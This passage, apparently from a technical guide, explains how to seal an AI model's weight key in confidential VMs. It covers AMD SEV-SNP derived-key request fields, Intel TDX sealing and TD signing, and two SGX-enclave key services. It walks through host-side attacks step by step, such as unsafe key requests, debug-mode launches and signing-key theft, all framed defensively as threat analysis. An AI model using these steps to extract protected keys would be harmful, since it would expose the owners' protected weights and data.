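The VLEK lets a provider sign attestation reports with a key that doesn't identify a particular chip. AMD's key service computes it from the provider's seed and the TCB version, then encrypts it for one machine. Because the VLEK itself doesn't depend on the chip, two machines with the same seed and TCB version should derive the same sealing key if all other inputs match. This would let a sealed copy from host A open on host B, but it would also let an attacker try to open the copy on any of those machines. AMD refers to each provider's "seeds" in the plural, so a provider's machines may not all share one. AMD also keeps the seeds,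 so, unlike Intel with SGX, it could in principle compute sealing keys that depend on the VLEK.

The VMRK is no use for sealing in an ordinary VM, because the firmware generates a new one at each launch. The program could seal the weight key without any error but be unable to open the sealed copy after the next restart.

The way that Linux passes this choice to the firmware can cause a similar surprise. In AMD's message, the four bytes that Linux calls root_key_select contain two settings. Bit 0 selects the VMRK, and bits 1 and 2 choose between the other two roots:

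| root_key_select | Root |
|---|---|
| 0 | The VLEK if the machine has one, otherwise the VCEK |
| 1 | The VMRK |
| 2 | The VCEK |
| 4 | The VLEK |

If the program seals the weight key with root_key_select set to 0 on a machine without a VLEK, and the provider later loads one, the same request will return a different key after the next restart. Because the request still succeeds, the sealed copy looks damaged. Setting the field to 2 prevents this. The values 2 and 4 need firmware that implements version 1.54 or later, because earlier versions reserved those bits.

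### Whether the signer counts

Signing a VM is optional in SEV-SNP, unlike in SGX, where the signer signs every enclave. The owner can sign a structure called an ID block, which contains the VM's expected measurement, policy, family and image IDs, and SVN. The hypervisor gives the block to the firmware at the end of the launch. The firmware compares the measurement and policy with those of the launched VM and verifies the signature. If these checks pass, it stores the IDs and the SVN for use in attestation and key derivation.

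Because the ID block contains the measurement, the host can't attach the block for SVN 5 to the old program at SVN 4, and the owner has to sign a new block for each build.

According to AMD's list of key inputs, the firmware always mixes the key that signed the ID block into the sealing key. Anyone can write an ID block, so without this input the host could copy the owner's family ID, image ID and SVN into its own block, sign it with its own key, and derive the owner's sealing key. SEV-SNP therefore binds the sealing key to the signer, as long as the owner supplies an ID block.

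AMD calls the key that signs the block the ID key. The owner can certify the ID key with a second key, the author key, which the firmware then uses in the derivation instead of the ID key. This lets the owner replace a lost or expired ID key without losing access to the sealed copies. But anyone whose ID key is certified by the same author key counts as the same signer, so teams that mustn't read each other's data need separate author keys. Adding an author key later changes every sealing key, because the firmware stops using the ID key in the derivation.

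A VM without an ID block has no signer. AMD's firmware sets the stored digests of both keys to zero at the start of a launch and replaces them only if it receives an ID block. All VMs without one therefore appear to have the same value in place of a signer, and the host can start any number of them.

The owner can test the binding before relying on it by launching the same image twice on one machine, with ID blocks that differ only in who signed them, and making the same key request in both VMs. The two keys should differ. The attestation report includes a digest of the ID key, so the owner's verifier should also check this digest to confirm that the provider passed the ID block on before it releases the weight key.

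### An unsafe request and a safe one

During the Linux review of this call, Peter Gonda of Google asked whether two guests on the same platform would get the same key if each request selected the VCEK and no guest-specific inputs. Singh (2022) replied, "That could work", and explained that VMs could use this to share a key without a key-exchange protocol. He recommended instead that each VM use its derived key to produce a lasting identity key, then sign its key exchanges with the identity key.

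A shared key may be handy for communication, but it defeats the purpose of sealing. The attack is simple if the owner's VM has no ID block:

1. The program on host A requests a key with guest_field_select at 0 and seals the weight key.
2. The host copies the sealed copy and starts a confidential VM that contains its own software. It supplies no ID block and uses the same host data.
3. The host's software makes the same request and gets the same key.
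4. It opens the sealed copy and decrypts the 800 GB of weights.

The owner's service works normally throughout. The host needs no flaw in the processor or in the owner's program.

For the running example, these two requests differ in only two fields:

| Field | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| root_key_select | 0 | 2 |
| guest_field_select | 0 | 37 (hex) |
| vmpl | 0 | 0 |
| guest_svn | 4 | 4 |
| tcb_version | Committed version | Committed version |

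The hexadecimal value 37 (1 + 2 + 4 + 10 + 20) selects the policy, both IDs, the guest SVN and the TCB version. The unsafe request has the right version numbers, but they have no effect. The next table shows which VMs on host A can get the program's sealing key by making the same request, if the host uses the same host data and the machine has no VLEK.

| VM on host A | Unsafe, no ID block | Unsafe, owner's ID block | Safe, owner's ID block |
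|---|---|---|---|
| The host's own software | Same key | Different key | Different key or refused |
| The owner's program in debug mode | Same key | Different key | Refused |
| Another product from the same owner, at SVN 4 | Same key | Same key | Different key |
| The program at SVN 3 | Same key | Same key | Refused |
| The program at SVN 5 | Same key | Same key | Same key |

The ID block keeps the host's own software from deriving the key even with the unsafe request, because the signer always affects the derived key. The selection bits separate the owner's programs from one another and stop an old release from opening new copies, which the ID block doesn't do. For the safe request to work across releases, the owner must keep the policy and both IDs the same and change only the SVN.

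Debug mode needs more care in SEV-SNP than in SGX, where the processor always includes the DEBUG bit in the key. In SEV-SNP, the debug setting is part of the guest policy, which affects the key only if bit 0 of guest_field_select is set. The measurement doesn't cover the policy. So if the key is derived from the measurement without the policy and the VM has no ID block, the host can launch the owner's exact image with debugging allowed, let the program unseal the weight key, and decrypt the VM's memory with a firmware command.

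An ID block prevents the host from launching the VM with a different policy, because the firmware compares the policy in the block with the one used at launch. If the host leaves out the block, the signer's key is missing and the sealing key changes. The firmware should also refuse the safe request from such a VM, because a VM without an ID block has an SVN of zero and can't request version 4. But the owner might have signed an ID block for a debug build with the same IDs and SVN. Setting bit 0 includes the policy in the key derivation, so even that build gets a different key. A second reason to include the policy is that it determines whether the host may attach a migration agent, which can receive the VM's secrets.

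An owner whose provider doesn't accept ID blocks can still make a safe request by selecting the policy, the measurement and the TCB version (0x29). This ties the key to one exact build. With or without an ID block, though, the measurement covers only what the host loads at launch. If the VM reads the serving program from disk later, the measured boot code has to verify it. Otherwise the host can replace the program on disk and get the sealing key from inside a VM with the right measurement.

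### What the program has to remember

The program needs the same five values to derive the key again after a restart, but it should store only guest_svn and tcb_version beside the sealed copy and keep the other three in its code. If the program read guest_field_select from the disk, the host could change the stored value to zero. In a VM without an ID block, the host can derive the key for that request, so it could forge a sealed copy containing a weight key it chose, and the program would accept it. If the program then reused the altered request to seal the real weight key, the host could open that copy too.

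The request doesn't contain the values of the policy, IDs, measurement or host data, but the program can save them from its attestation report when it seals. If the sealed copy later fails to open, comparing the saved values with the current report shows which have changed.

SEV-SNP also has no equivalent of KEYID, the random value that gives an SGX program a new sealing key each time. Identical requests on the same chip return the same key if the launch values are also the same. A program that needs separate keys for separate purposes has to derive them itself, for example by hashing the firmware's key with a label and a random value that it also stores.

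### Whether a cloud allows the call

AMD's specification and the Linux kernel documentation don't list which clouds let their customers use SNP_GET_DERIVED_KEY. A provider can offer SEV-SNP attestation and still disable the VCEK as a root, so the owner has to test SNP_GET_DERIVED_KEY on the exact type of machine they plan to rent.

The provider can restrict the call in several ways. It can disable the VCEK for a single VM at launch, which leaves only the VLEK and the VMRK. It can also set a machine-wide option called MaskChipKey, which blocks keys derived from both the VCEK and the VLEK and leaves attestation reports unsigned. The hypervisor can also drop the message.

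A test program can request a key with root_key_select at 2, print a hash of the key, restart the VM and repeat the request. The result usually points to the cause:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| /dev/sev-guest doesn't exist | The driver isn't loaded, or the VM has no direct access to the firmware |
| Status 27 (hex), invalid key | The provider has disabled the VCEK for this VM or set MaskChipKey |
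| Status 16 (hex), invalid parameters | A version or VMPL is outside its limit, or the firmware is older than version 1.54 |
| A different key after the restart | The VM moved to another chip, or a launch value such as the host data changed |
| The same key after the restart | The VCEK works for sealing on this machine |

The attestation report normally includes an identifier for the chip, which shows whether the VM has moved. One successful restart test doesn't prove that the provider will always restart the VM on the same machine. If it restarts the VM elsewhere, the program has to contact the owner's key service again.

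## Deriving a sealing key in Intel TDX

Intel (2026) defines sealing for TDX in the May 2026 edition of the base specification, so the common claim among developers that TDX has no sealing is only partly right. A confidential VM, which Intel calls a trust domain (TD), can use the TDG.MR.KEY.GET function to get a key that depends on the machine and on the TD's code and configuration. The same request returns the same key after a restart.

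The function may not be available on host A, though. In an April 2026 draft of its more detailed interface reference, Intel (2026) labels sealing as unreleased and says its details may change. Until Intel releases it, a TD can get a sealing key from an SGX enclave on the same machine, and two projects have published ways to do this.

### Which machines have the function

In TDX, the sealing key comes from the TDX module, which is Intel software that builds and manages the TDs on a machine. The provider can replace the module with a newer one, so whether sealing works on host A depends on the module's version as well as on the processor. The module announces its features in a 64-bit field called TDX_FEATURES0:

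| Bit | Name | What it announces |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | HW_SEALING | TDG.MR.KEY.GET |
| 22 | TD_SIGNING_AND_SVN | Signer identities and SVNs for TDs |
| 56 | SEALKEY_128 | 128-bit sealing keys |
| 57 | SEALKEY_256 | 256-bit sealing keys |

Software in the TD can read these bits with the TDG.SYS.RD function. A bit is 1 only if both the module and the platform support the feature. Since signing has its own bit, a machine might tie keys to exact code but not to a signer. Intel's draft labels signing as unreleased too.

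### What the module measures

SGX and SEV-SNP each produce one measurement of the code, completed before the code runs. A TD has five measurements. MRTD covers what the host loads while building the TD, and four run-time measurement registers (RTMRs) cover what the TD loads afterwards.

The TDX module calculates MRTD as a SHA-384 hash. As Intel describes, it hashes the address of each page that the host adds, along with the page's contents in 256-byte chunks, and finishes before the TD starts. Those pages usually contain just the VM's firmware, which then loads the kernel. As the TD boots, its software measures each new component and records the result in an RTMR. It can't write a value of its choice there, and can only extend the register:

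new RTMR = SHA-384(old RTMR ‖ x)

Here x is the hash of the next component, and ‖ joins two values end to end. All four registers start at zero, so their final values depend on every x and the order in which the hashes were added.

If a key is meant to depend on exact code, it must be derived from both MRTD and the RTMRs. If it is derived from MRTD alone, the host can start the owner's firmware with a different kernel and get the same key. If it is derived from the RTMRs alone, the host can write its own firmware that extends the registers with the values the owner's software would produce, without running that software. Using both prevents these attacks because replacing the firmware changes MRTD, and the owner's firmware records a different kernel in the RTMRs.

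The RTMRs can keep changing while the TD runs, so the program has to request its key at the same point in every start. The owner can also use this to block later access to the sealing key. Suppose the program on host A derives a key that depends on RTMR3, opens its sealed copy and then extends RTMR3 with a fixed value. An attacker who takes over the program later can't derive the sealing key again until the TD restarts, because RTMR3 can't be returned to its old value. This protects anything else that the program sealed under the same key and hasn't opened, but not the weight key, which is still in memory.

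### Describing the key

The program describes the key it wants in a 128-byte structure called TDKEYREQUEST. The draft reference gives these fields:

| Field | Size | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| KEYNAME | 2 bytes | The kind of key, where 0 means a sealing key |
| SWKEYNAME | 1 byte | A label that the TD's software chooses |
| KEYSIZE_BITMAP | 1 byte | Acceptable sizes: bit 0 for 128 bits, bit 1 for 256 bits |
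| KEYPOLICY | 8 bytes | Which measurements and identities count |
| ATTRIBUTES_MASK | 8 bytes | Which of the TD's attributes count, such as debug mode |
| XFAM_MASK | 8 bytes | Which of the TD's extended processor features count |
| CPUSVN | 16 bytes | Security version of the processor and its microcode |
| TEE_TCB_SVN | 16 bytes | Security version of the TDX module |
| ISVSVN | 2 bytes | Security version of the program |
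| MRCONFIGSVN and MROWNERCONFIGSVN | 2 bytes each | Security versions of two configuration values |
| SALT | 32 bytes | A random value |

The remaining 30 bytes are reserved and must be zero. For the weight key on host A, the call would go like this:

1. The program fills in the structure with an ISVSVN of 4 and puts it in the TD's private memory, which the host can't read. It also chooses a private address for the key.
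2. Software in the TD executes the TDCALL instruction with function number 29 and the two addresses.
3. The TDX module checks the request, derives the key, writes it to the second address and returns its size in bits.
4. The program checks the status and the size, encrypts the weight key under the new sealing key, and erases the sealing key.

A TD can contain up to three nested VMs, and the call includes a number identifying the one that made the request. Intel lists this number among the inputs to the key derivation, so nested VMs can have separate keys, much as AMD's privilege levels can.

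The program should accept exactly one key size in the size field, because accepting both can cause a failure that's hard to trace. When both are accepted, the module uses the largest size that it and the platform support. Suppose host A supports only 128-bit keys when the program seals the weight key, and a later module adds 256-bit keys. The same request then succeeds but returns a different key, which can't open the sealed copy.

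### Choosing what counts

KEYPOLICY works like the field of the same name in SGX, but with more identities to choose from:

| Bit | Input | Who sets the value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | MRTD | The TDX module, by measuring |
| 1 | MROWNER, an ID for the TD's owner | The host |
| 2 | MRCONFIGID, an ID for the operating system's configuration, and its SVN | The host |
| 3 | MROWNERCONFIG, an ID for the workload's configuration, and its SVN | The host |
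| 8 | MRSIGROOT, the top signer in a chain | The TDX module, after checking a signature |
| 9 | MRSIGNER, the signer identity | The TDX module, after checking a signature |
| 10 | Product ID and ISVSVN | The TDX module, after checking a signature |
| 32 to 35 | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Software in the TD, by extending |

(The draft leaves room for a fifth RTMR in this field, although the module has only four.)

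The host supplies MROWNER and the two configuration IDs when it creates the TD, so MROWNER doesn't prove ownership. The host can give the same values to a TD that contains the host's own software. These values can separate the keys of one signed program that runs in several configurations, but they don't stop the host from obtaining those keys.

Here is what different policies would mean on host A, if the rest of the request is the same and the module treats the bits as the draft describes:

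| KEYPOLICY (hex) | What counts | What else could get the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No measurement or identity | Any TD, including one that the host wrote |
| 2 | MROWNER | Any TD that the host starts with the same MROWNER |
| 1 | MRTD | Any kernel that runs on the same firmware |
| F00000000 | The four RTMRs | The host's own firmware, if it repeats the extensions |
| F00000001 | MRTD and the four RTMRs | Only a TD that boots the same software |
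| 600 | Signer, product ID and SVN | Other releases of this product that the owner signed, if their SVN allows it |

The draft lists no error for an empty policy, so a mistake here could go unnoticed, as in SGX and SEV-SNP.

Bit 10 of the policy covers both the program's SVN and its product ID. If the policy leaves out this bit, the SVN presumably has no effect on the key, as when a program on an AMD machine leaves out bit 4.

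Intel's draft defines an error, TDX_SVN_INVALID, for an SVN that the current configuration doesn't allow, but its description of the function doesn't give the exact rule. According to the base specification, a TD on the same machine can open sealed data if its measurements, configuration and SVNs are "compatible" with those used to derive the key. This suggests that TDX follows the SGX rule, under which the program at SVN 5 could request the key for version 4, but the program at SVN 4 couldn't request the key for version 5. The owner should test both cases before relying on this rule.

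The program should select the DEBUG bit in ATTRIBUTES_MASK itself, or a debuggable copy of the TD may be able to unseal the weight key. In SGX, debug mode always changes the sealing key, but the draft doesn't describe such a rule for TDX, and MRTD doesn't cover the debug setting. Selecting every bit in both masks would cause the same problem as in SGX, where a newly enabled processor feature changes the key.

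### Restarting and reading the errors

To repeat the request after a restart, the program must save the salt, ISVSVN, CPUSVN and TEE_TCB_SVN with the sealed copy. These values total 66 bytes and aren't secret. As in SEV-SNP, the policy and the other settings belong in the program's code, where the host can't change them.

The function returns one of these results:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
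| TDX_OPERAND_INVALID | The module has no sealing function, or the request is malformed |
| TDX_MR_KEY_GET_NOT_SUPPORTED | The host has turned sealing keys off for this TD, and the TD hasn't overridden that |
| TDX_KEY_SIZE_INVALID | The module supports none of the requested sizes |
| TDX_SVN_INVALID | The request contains a version that this TD or platform may not use |
| TDX_OPERAND_BUSY | Another operation is using the same data, so the program should try again |
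| Success, but the sealed copy doesn't open | A measurement, selected setting or key size has changed, or the TD is on another machine |

The busy result can occur when one virtual processor requests a key while another extends an RTMR, because the module doesn't let the two operations overlap. If the key depends on that RTMR, the program has to run them in a fixed order rather than just retry, because their order changes the key.

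### How a TD gets a signer

The processor checks an SGX enclave's signature while loading it, so the signer is known before the enclave runs. A TD gets a signer only after it has booted. By then the RTMRs hold measurements of the kernel and the serving program, so the signature can cover them as well as the firmware.

The owner's signature is in a structure called TDSIGSTRUCT. For SVN 4, the process is as follows:

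1. The owner calculates the MRTD and RTMR values that the release should produce. It puts them in a TDSIGSTRUCT with a product ID and an SVN of 4, and signs the structure with a 3072-bit RSA key.
2. Host A builds and starts the TD. The module has completed MRTD, and the RTMRs are zero.
3. The TD boots and extends the RTMRs until they reach the values that the owner expects.
4. Software in the TD passes the TDSIGSTRUCT to the module with a function called TDG.MR.ASSIGNSVNS.
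5. The module verifies the signature and compares the reference values with the TD's current measurements. If they don't match, it returns TDX_SIGSTRUCT_MISMATCH.
6. If they match, the module records a hash of the owner's public key as MRSIGNER, along with the product ID and the SVN.
7. The program can now request a sealing key with KEYPOLICY at 600.

This key doesn't depend directly on MRTD or the RTMRs, so a new release with a new signature can still get it. The code is checked in step 5 instead.

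That check covers only the measurements that the owner selects in the TDSIGSTRUCT. The structure isn't secret, so the host can copy it from the disk. If the owner selected only MRTD, the host could boot its own kernel on the owner's firmware, submit the copied structure, and get the owner's signer identity at SVN 4. If the owner selected only the RTMRs, the host could run its own firmware and have it reproduce the expected values. The owner therefore has to select MRTD and every RTMR that covers code with access to the weight key.

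The signer fields stay at zero until a TD makes the call. If the program skips step 4 and the module accepts the key request anyway, any unsigned TD may be able to get the same key, as with AMD VMs that have no ID block. Before sealing, the program should read its own attestation report and confirm that MRSIGNER contains the hash of the owner's key.

A TDSIGSTRUCT can also be part of a chain, like a certificate. The TD submits the structures one at a time, starting with the one for its own code, and the module records the last signer as MRSIGROOT. A key that depends on MRSIGROOT but not MRSIGNER should stay the same when the owner changes their everyday signing key, much as a key from AMD's firmware does when the owner uses an author key. All signers in the same chain share that root, so the product ID has to distinguish their programs.

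Intel says the design could allow separate SVNs for different layers of software, but TDX currently supports only one. The firmware, kernel and serving program on host A therefore share SVN 4, and a security fix to any of them requires raising it to 5.

The draft's description of the signature is still rough. It requires 4,096-byte alignment for the structure in one place and 2,048-byte alignment in another, and it lists the MRTD reference value as 8 bytes, although the hash is 48 bytes long. Code written from the draft now will probably have to change.

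### Getting the key from an SGX enclave

An SGX enclave on the same machine can already provide a TD with a sealing key. The enclave gets its own sealing key with the EGETKEY instruction, combines it with the TD's measurements, and sends the result to the TD. It recomputes the same key at each request and stores nothing, unlike the enclave described earlier, which holds the weight key for a VM.

Cocoon's *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)* documents one such design. Cocoon is a computing network that runs its workers in TDs and makes payments on the TON blockchain. *Loose SEAL* describes another design, a proof of concept that the blockchain research organisation Flashbots developed with Andrew Miller. Both projects built these services because they couldn't use native sealing. Cocoon expects native sealing to arrive with a release it calls TDX 2.0, but Intel's draft uses a feature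 bit to indicate support, so a program should test that bit instead of a version number.

In both designs, the untrusted host carries every message between the TD and the enclave, so the enclave has to verify which code is requesting a key and that the TD is on the same machine. Otherwise, a TD on a compromised machine could collect host A's keys. The TD also has to verify the enclave, because the host could run a fake one that returns a key the host knows.

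Cocoon uses a TDX report, an attestation that only the processor that made it can check. The steps are:

1. The TD creates a temporary key pair and gets a report that covers a hash of the public key.
2. It sends the report, the public key and a name for the sealing key, such as "worker-wallet", to the enclave through the host.
3. The enclave checks that the report covers the public key, and asks the processor to verify the report's authentication code.
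4. The enclave gets its own sealing key, which depends on its exact code, and calculates the TD's key.
5. It encrypts that key so that only the holder of the TD's temporary private key can read it. It returns the result with an SGX quote, which is an attestation that other machines can verify. The quote covers both the TD's public key and the encrypted result.
6. The TD verifies the quote, both hashes and the enclave's measurement, then decrypts the key.

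The calculation in step 4 is:

key = SHA-256(sealing key ‖ TD information hash ‖ TCB information hash ‖ SHA-256(key name))

The inputs are 16, 48, 48 and 32 bytes long, and the result is a 32-byte key. The TD information hash covers the measurements and configuration, and the TCB information hash covers the TDX module. On host A, the program could use the derived key to seal the weight key. Cocoon uses the derived key for disk encryption and wallets.

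The processor's check in step 3 proves that the TD and the enclave run on the same machine. The authentication code in the report depends on a secret that never leaves the processor, so a report from host B fails verification on host A. Intel notes that verification can also fail if the provider updates the microcode or the TDX module after the TD created the report, so the TD should retry with a new report before treating the failure as an error.

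Cocoon stresses that the TD must check the enclave's measurement in step 6, because a fake enclave could skip step 3. The TD should also reject an enclave in debug mode, which has the same measurement but can't keep the key secret from the host.

Loose SEAL uses signed quotes in both directions. The TD puts its temporary public key in a TDX quote and sends it to the enclave. The enclave verifies the quote, creates one of its own, and compares the two quotes' PPIDs, which identify the platform. If they match, it derives the key and encrypts it to the TD's public key. Its reply includes a quote with a hash of the encrypted key, which the TD verifies before decrypting. The authors describe the derivation in words, which amount to this:

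key = KDF(enclave's sealing key, MRTD, RTMR0, RTMR1, RTMR2, RTMR3)

KDF stands for a key derivation function, which turns these inputs into a new key.

To prove that both sides are on the same machine, Loose SEAL uses a quote and Cocoon uses a report. Anyone with Intel's certificates can verify a quote from any machine, so Loose SEAL also has to compare the platform IDs. Cocoon's report needs no certificates and takes about 1 ms to create, compared with about 50 ms for a quote, but the time saved is trivial for a service that takes minutes to load 800 GB of weights. Cocoon's TD still has to verify a quote in the reply, so with either design, host A should keep the certificates on its own disk if a restart mustn't depend on the network.

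### What changes the borrowed key

The two formulas produce the same key after an ordinary restart, but differ after other changes on host A:

| What changes | Cocoon | Loose SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only a restart | Same key | Same key |
| The measured program or kernel | Different key | Different key |
| The TDX module, followed by a restart of the TD | Different key | Same key |
| A configuration ID set by the host | Different key | Same key |
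| The TD runs in debug mode | Different key | Same key, unless the enclave refuses |
| The machine | Different key | Different key |

The debug row matters most for confidentiality. Cocoon's hash includes the TD's attributes, so a debuggable copy of the program gets a different key that can't decrypt the sealed data. Loose SEAL's derivation takes only the five measurements, so anyone who builds on it has to make the enclave read the attributes in the quote and refuse debuggable TDs.

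The difference after a module update comes from the TCB information in Intel's draft, which contains the security version and measurement of the module that created the TD, plus the security version of the module running now. Any new build of the module has a new measurement, so Cocoon's key changes even if the update fixes no security flaw.

The provider can also update the module while TDs keep running. If the update raises the module's security version, Cocoon's formula gives three keys in a row:

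| When the TD asks | Version at creation | Module measured at creation | Version now | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Old | Old | Old | K1 |
| After the update, before a restart | Old | Old | New | K2 |
| After the restart | New | New | New | K3 |

If a program notices the update and immediately reseals the weight key under K2, it can't open the new copy after the restart. Cocoon avoids this in normal use because its TDs request their keys while booting. But it can't derive K1 again either, because the enclave takes the TCB information from the current report and the request has no field for an older version. After the restart, the program on host A would have to get the weight key from the owner's key service again.

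Loose SEAL keeps working after the same update but is less secure, because TDs under the old and updated modules get the same key. If the update repaired a flaw, a host that manages to reload the old module could exploit that flaw to open copies the program sealed after the repair. The enclave could reduce this risk by refusing quotes from outdated platforms.

Intel's own request should avoid this choice because the program supplies the TEE_TCB_SVN value. If TDX follows the SGX rule, the program can still request the old key after an update, but the old module can't produce the new key. An enclave could do the same by letting the TD specify an older security version, checking that it is no higher than the current one, and using it to derive the key.

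Loose SEAL also considers dropping MRTD from the derivation in case a TCB recovery changes it, leaving only the RTMRs. That would be a serious mistake, because the host's own firmware could then extend the RTMRs with the expected values and receive the key.

Changes to the enclave or to the processor's microcode are a separate problem. Cocoon's enclave uses a sealing key that depends on the enclave's own measurement, so a new build of the enclave changes the key of every TD it serves. Loose SEAL describes its service as meant only for restarts without processor changes. If the enclave's own TCB changes, it expects the TD to recover its data from other machines.

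### Who has to run the enclave

An SGX enclave can't run inside a TD, so somebody has to run it on the host. Loose SEAL works only on bare-metal machines, which one customer controls entirely, because a cloud customer can't ensure that two rented VMs run on the same machine. An owner who rents just the TD on host A needs the provider to run the enclave. The owner doesn't have to trust the provider with the key, but the provider can stop the service by turning the enclave off.

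The approach also depends on TDX machines continuing to support SGX. A Loose SEAL author told a reader that Intel had made no official commitment to this, but that TDX relied on SGX for attestation and he saw no sign of its removal. That reliance is now weaker, because the May 2026 specification also describes attestation without an SGX enclave, using a separate security engine and a special TD that signs quotes. An owner who adopts either design should therefore keep the code that requests the sealing key separate from the rest of the program, so that it can later call TDG.MR.KEY.GET instead. That function will return a different key, so the program will have to unseal the weight key while the enclave still works and reseal it with the new key.

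## Choosing between exact code identity and signer identity

A sealing key can depend on the exact code that requests it or on who signed that code. SGX and TDX programs choose between the two. On an AMD machine with a signed ID block, the key always depends on the signer, and the program chooses whether it also depends on the exact code. The choice determines which programs, including future ones, can open the sealed copy of the weight key on host A.

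*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) summarises the choice for SGX as one between a single binary and every program from the same developer. It omits the limits that the product ID and SVN can add to signer identity.

### Which programs can open the copy

Suppose version 4 has sealed the weight key on host A, and somebody starts another program there and gives it the sealed copy. The table applies if the sealing key depends on whether debug mode is on, as it always does in SGX.

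| Program on host A | Exact identity | Signer identity alone | Signer identity, product ID and SVN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Version 4, same build | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version 4, rebuilt with a new compiler | No | Yes | Yes |
| Version 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A debug build of version 4 | No | No | No |
| A second product from the same signer, at SVN 4 | No | Yes | No |
| A program signed with the stolen signing key | No | Yes | Yes |
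| The host's program, signed with the host's own key | No | No | No |

Product IDs separate a signer's applications only if the signer gives each one a different ID. Sharing sealed data between applications can be useful, and Intel presents it as a benefit of signer identity. But if the signer gives all its applications the same ID, a flaw in any of them can expose the weights.

Exact identity limits which builds can open the sealed copy, but not how many instances of a build can run. Intel's guide for SGX developers notes that two running instances of an enclave get the same sealing key, even in different virtual machines.

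Neither choice stops a flawed version 4 from opening the copy it sealed. Anati and colleagues recommend exact identity for secrets that nobody should use after a vulnerability is discovered, such as a login credential that the service provider can cancel and replace. That reasoning doesn't apply to the weight key, because version 5 needs the same key as version 4.

### What a thief can do with the signing key

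If the sealing key depends on the signer, a thief who has the owner's signing key can get the weight key as follows:

1. The thief writes a short program that derives the sealing key, opens the sealed copy and prints the weight key.
2. The thief signs this program with the owner's product ID and a high SVN. The signer sets both values, so neither gets in the way.
3. The host runs the program on host A and gives it the sealed copy.
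4. The host uses the printed key to decrypt the 800 GB file.

The thief needs the host's cooperation or control of the machine, because another processor would derive a different sealing key. If an owner has two hundred hosts, each holds a sealed copy of the same weight key, and the thief needs only the one that is easiest to reach. The attack does not involve the owner's key service, so it does not appear in that service's logs.

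If a signing key is stolen, switching to a new one doesn't protect existing sealed copies, because a program signed with the stolen key still has the old signer identity and can still derive the old sealing keys.

Sealing to exact code identity stops this attack because the thief's program has a different measurement. But Intel's guide also warns that a thief can write a program that passes attestation as one of the owner's. If the owner's verifier checks only the signer, the thief can request the weight key from the key service without the sealed copy. Exact sealing therefore helps against a stolen signing key only if the verifier checks the measurement too.

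Intel recommends giving as few people as possible access to the signing key and keeping it in another enclave or in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that signs data without revealing its key. It also recommends separate keys for test and release builds. A program signed with the test key then has a different signer identity, so someone who steals the test key from a developer's laptop can't use it to unseal data that a release build sealed.

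### Pressure and mistakes

A signer can also misuse a key that nobody has stolen. A government could order the signer to write and sign the same program a thief would, or an employee could do it secretly.

The risk of sealing to signer identity depends on who signs the serving program. If the owner of the weights signs it, the added risk is small, because anyone who could pressure the owner into signing a program that leaks the weights could also pressure it into releasing the weight key from its key service. The risk is greater if another company signs the program, such as a vendor of inference software, because that company could read the weights on any machine whose host helps it. If the cloud provider signs the program, it is both signer and host, so a signer-based seal doesn't protect the weights from it.

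Secret Network is a blockchain that runs its smart contracts in SGX enclaves. Every node seals the same secret, from which the network's encryption keys derive. In 2020, the network's developer, SCRT Labs, chose to seal this secret to signer identity, so it could have signed a program that revealed the secret and decrypted the data of everyone on the network. SCRT Labs' *Request for Feedback*, which describes the situation as of October 2023, acknowledges this power and says that the company never used it. It also says that the company chose signer identity because building a safe alternative would have delayed the launch by at least six months and possibly a year.

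Carelessness is harder to guard against, because a careless signer can follow the whole signing procedure and still sign malicious code. *Malware in the SGX supply chain* (2019) describes a two-step procedure in which the developer's machine calculates the measurement and a separate facility with access to the signing key then signs it. The paper's attack changes the program before the first step, so the measurement matches the altered code, the signature is valid, and the processor's checks pass when it loads the program. An HSM doesn't prevent this, because it signs the altered measurement like any other.

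Exact identity gives partial protection here. The altered version 5 can't open version 4's copy by itself. But the owner believes version 5 is a normal release, so will approve its measurement and send it the weight key.

Reproducible builds are a better defence. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same binary. Two teams can then build version 5 on separate machines and compare the measurements before anyone approves the release. An attacker would have to alter both builds in the same way, or hide the malicious code in the source, where a reviewer might see it.

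### Somebody has to approve the next build

Signer identity has looked like the weaker choice so far, but exact code identity has a similar weakness when the program is updated. Version 5 needs the weight key under either choice, and with exact identity it can't open version 4's copy. The key has to reach it another way, and whoever controls that transfer can decide which program gets the key next.

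If version 5 gets the key from the owner's key service, whoever can edit the service's list of approved measurements decides which programs can get the key. Suppose one engineer's account can both edit the list and sign releases. An attacker who takes over the account can get the weight key under either scheme, by signing a malicious program if the key is sealed to the signer, or by approving the program's measurement if it is sealed to exact code. Exact code identity is stronger only if approving a build is harder than signing one.

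Secret Network tried to make approval harder with its upgrade proposal, *Secret Network v 1.18*, which moves the seal to exact code identity. The old enclave passes the secret to a new one only after the network has approved the new enclave's measurement. In SCRT Labs' earlier design, the old enclave verified this approval itself by checking signatures from more than two-thirds of the validators, the operators who confirm the network's transactions.

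With signer identity, the developers could repair a broken release by signing another one. With exact identity, the repaired release has a new measurement and can't read the secret, so one serious bug could lock the whole network out of its own data. The upgrade proposal therefore includes an emergency procedure that makes the old enclave export the secret again, to a repaired enclave. Validators with 66% of the voting power can authorise this, and so can any 11 of 25 validators on a fixed list, in case validators with more than 34% of the voting power can't or won't cooperate.

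An attacker will choose the easiest route, so the network's security depends on the 11 validators. They are a minority of the list (44%), but an attacker has to corrupt 11 separate organisations or people instead of one company. How much this improves security depends on how independent they are. According to the proposal, the list mixes early members, institutions and projects to make collusion unlikely.

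Changing the binding also leaves old copies sealed to the signer, so anyone who kept one could still open it with a program signed by SCRT Labs. The proposal includes a commitment to change the network's secret later.

A failed update is less dangerous for the owner of an AI model than for Secret Network. Secret Network's purpose is to avoid having a trusted party, so it can't leave a spare copy of its secret with one. The model's owner keeps the weight key in a key service, so a failed update on host A causes an outage rather than a permanent loss.

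Signer identity has a security advantage when a flaw turns up in version 4. The owner can ship version 5 to every host at once, and each host can open its existing sealed copy of the weight key without waiting for approvals. If approvals delay the update by a week, the flawed version handles the key for another week.

### Binding the key to a list of programs

Exact identity covers one program, but several programs may handle the weight key. Earlier, an SGX enclave held the key and released it to confidential VMs on an approved list. If the host supplies that list when the enclave starts, the enclave's measurement doesn't include it. The host can then do the following:

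1. It starts the owner's genuine enclave with a list that contains the measurement of the host's own VM.
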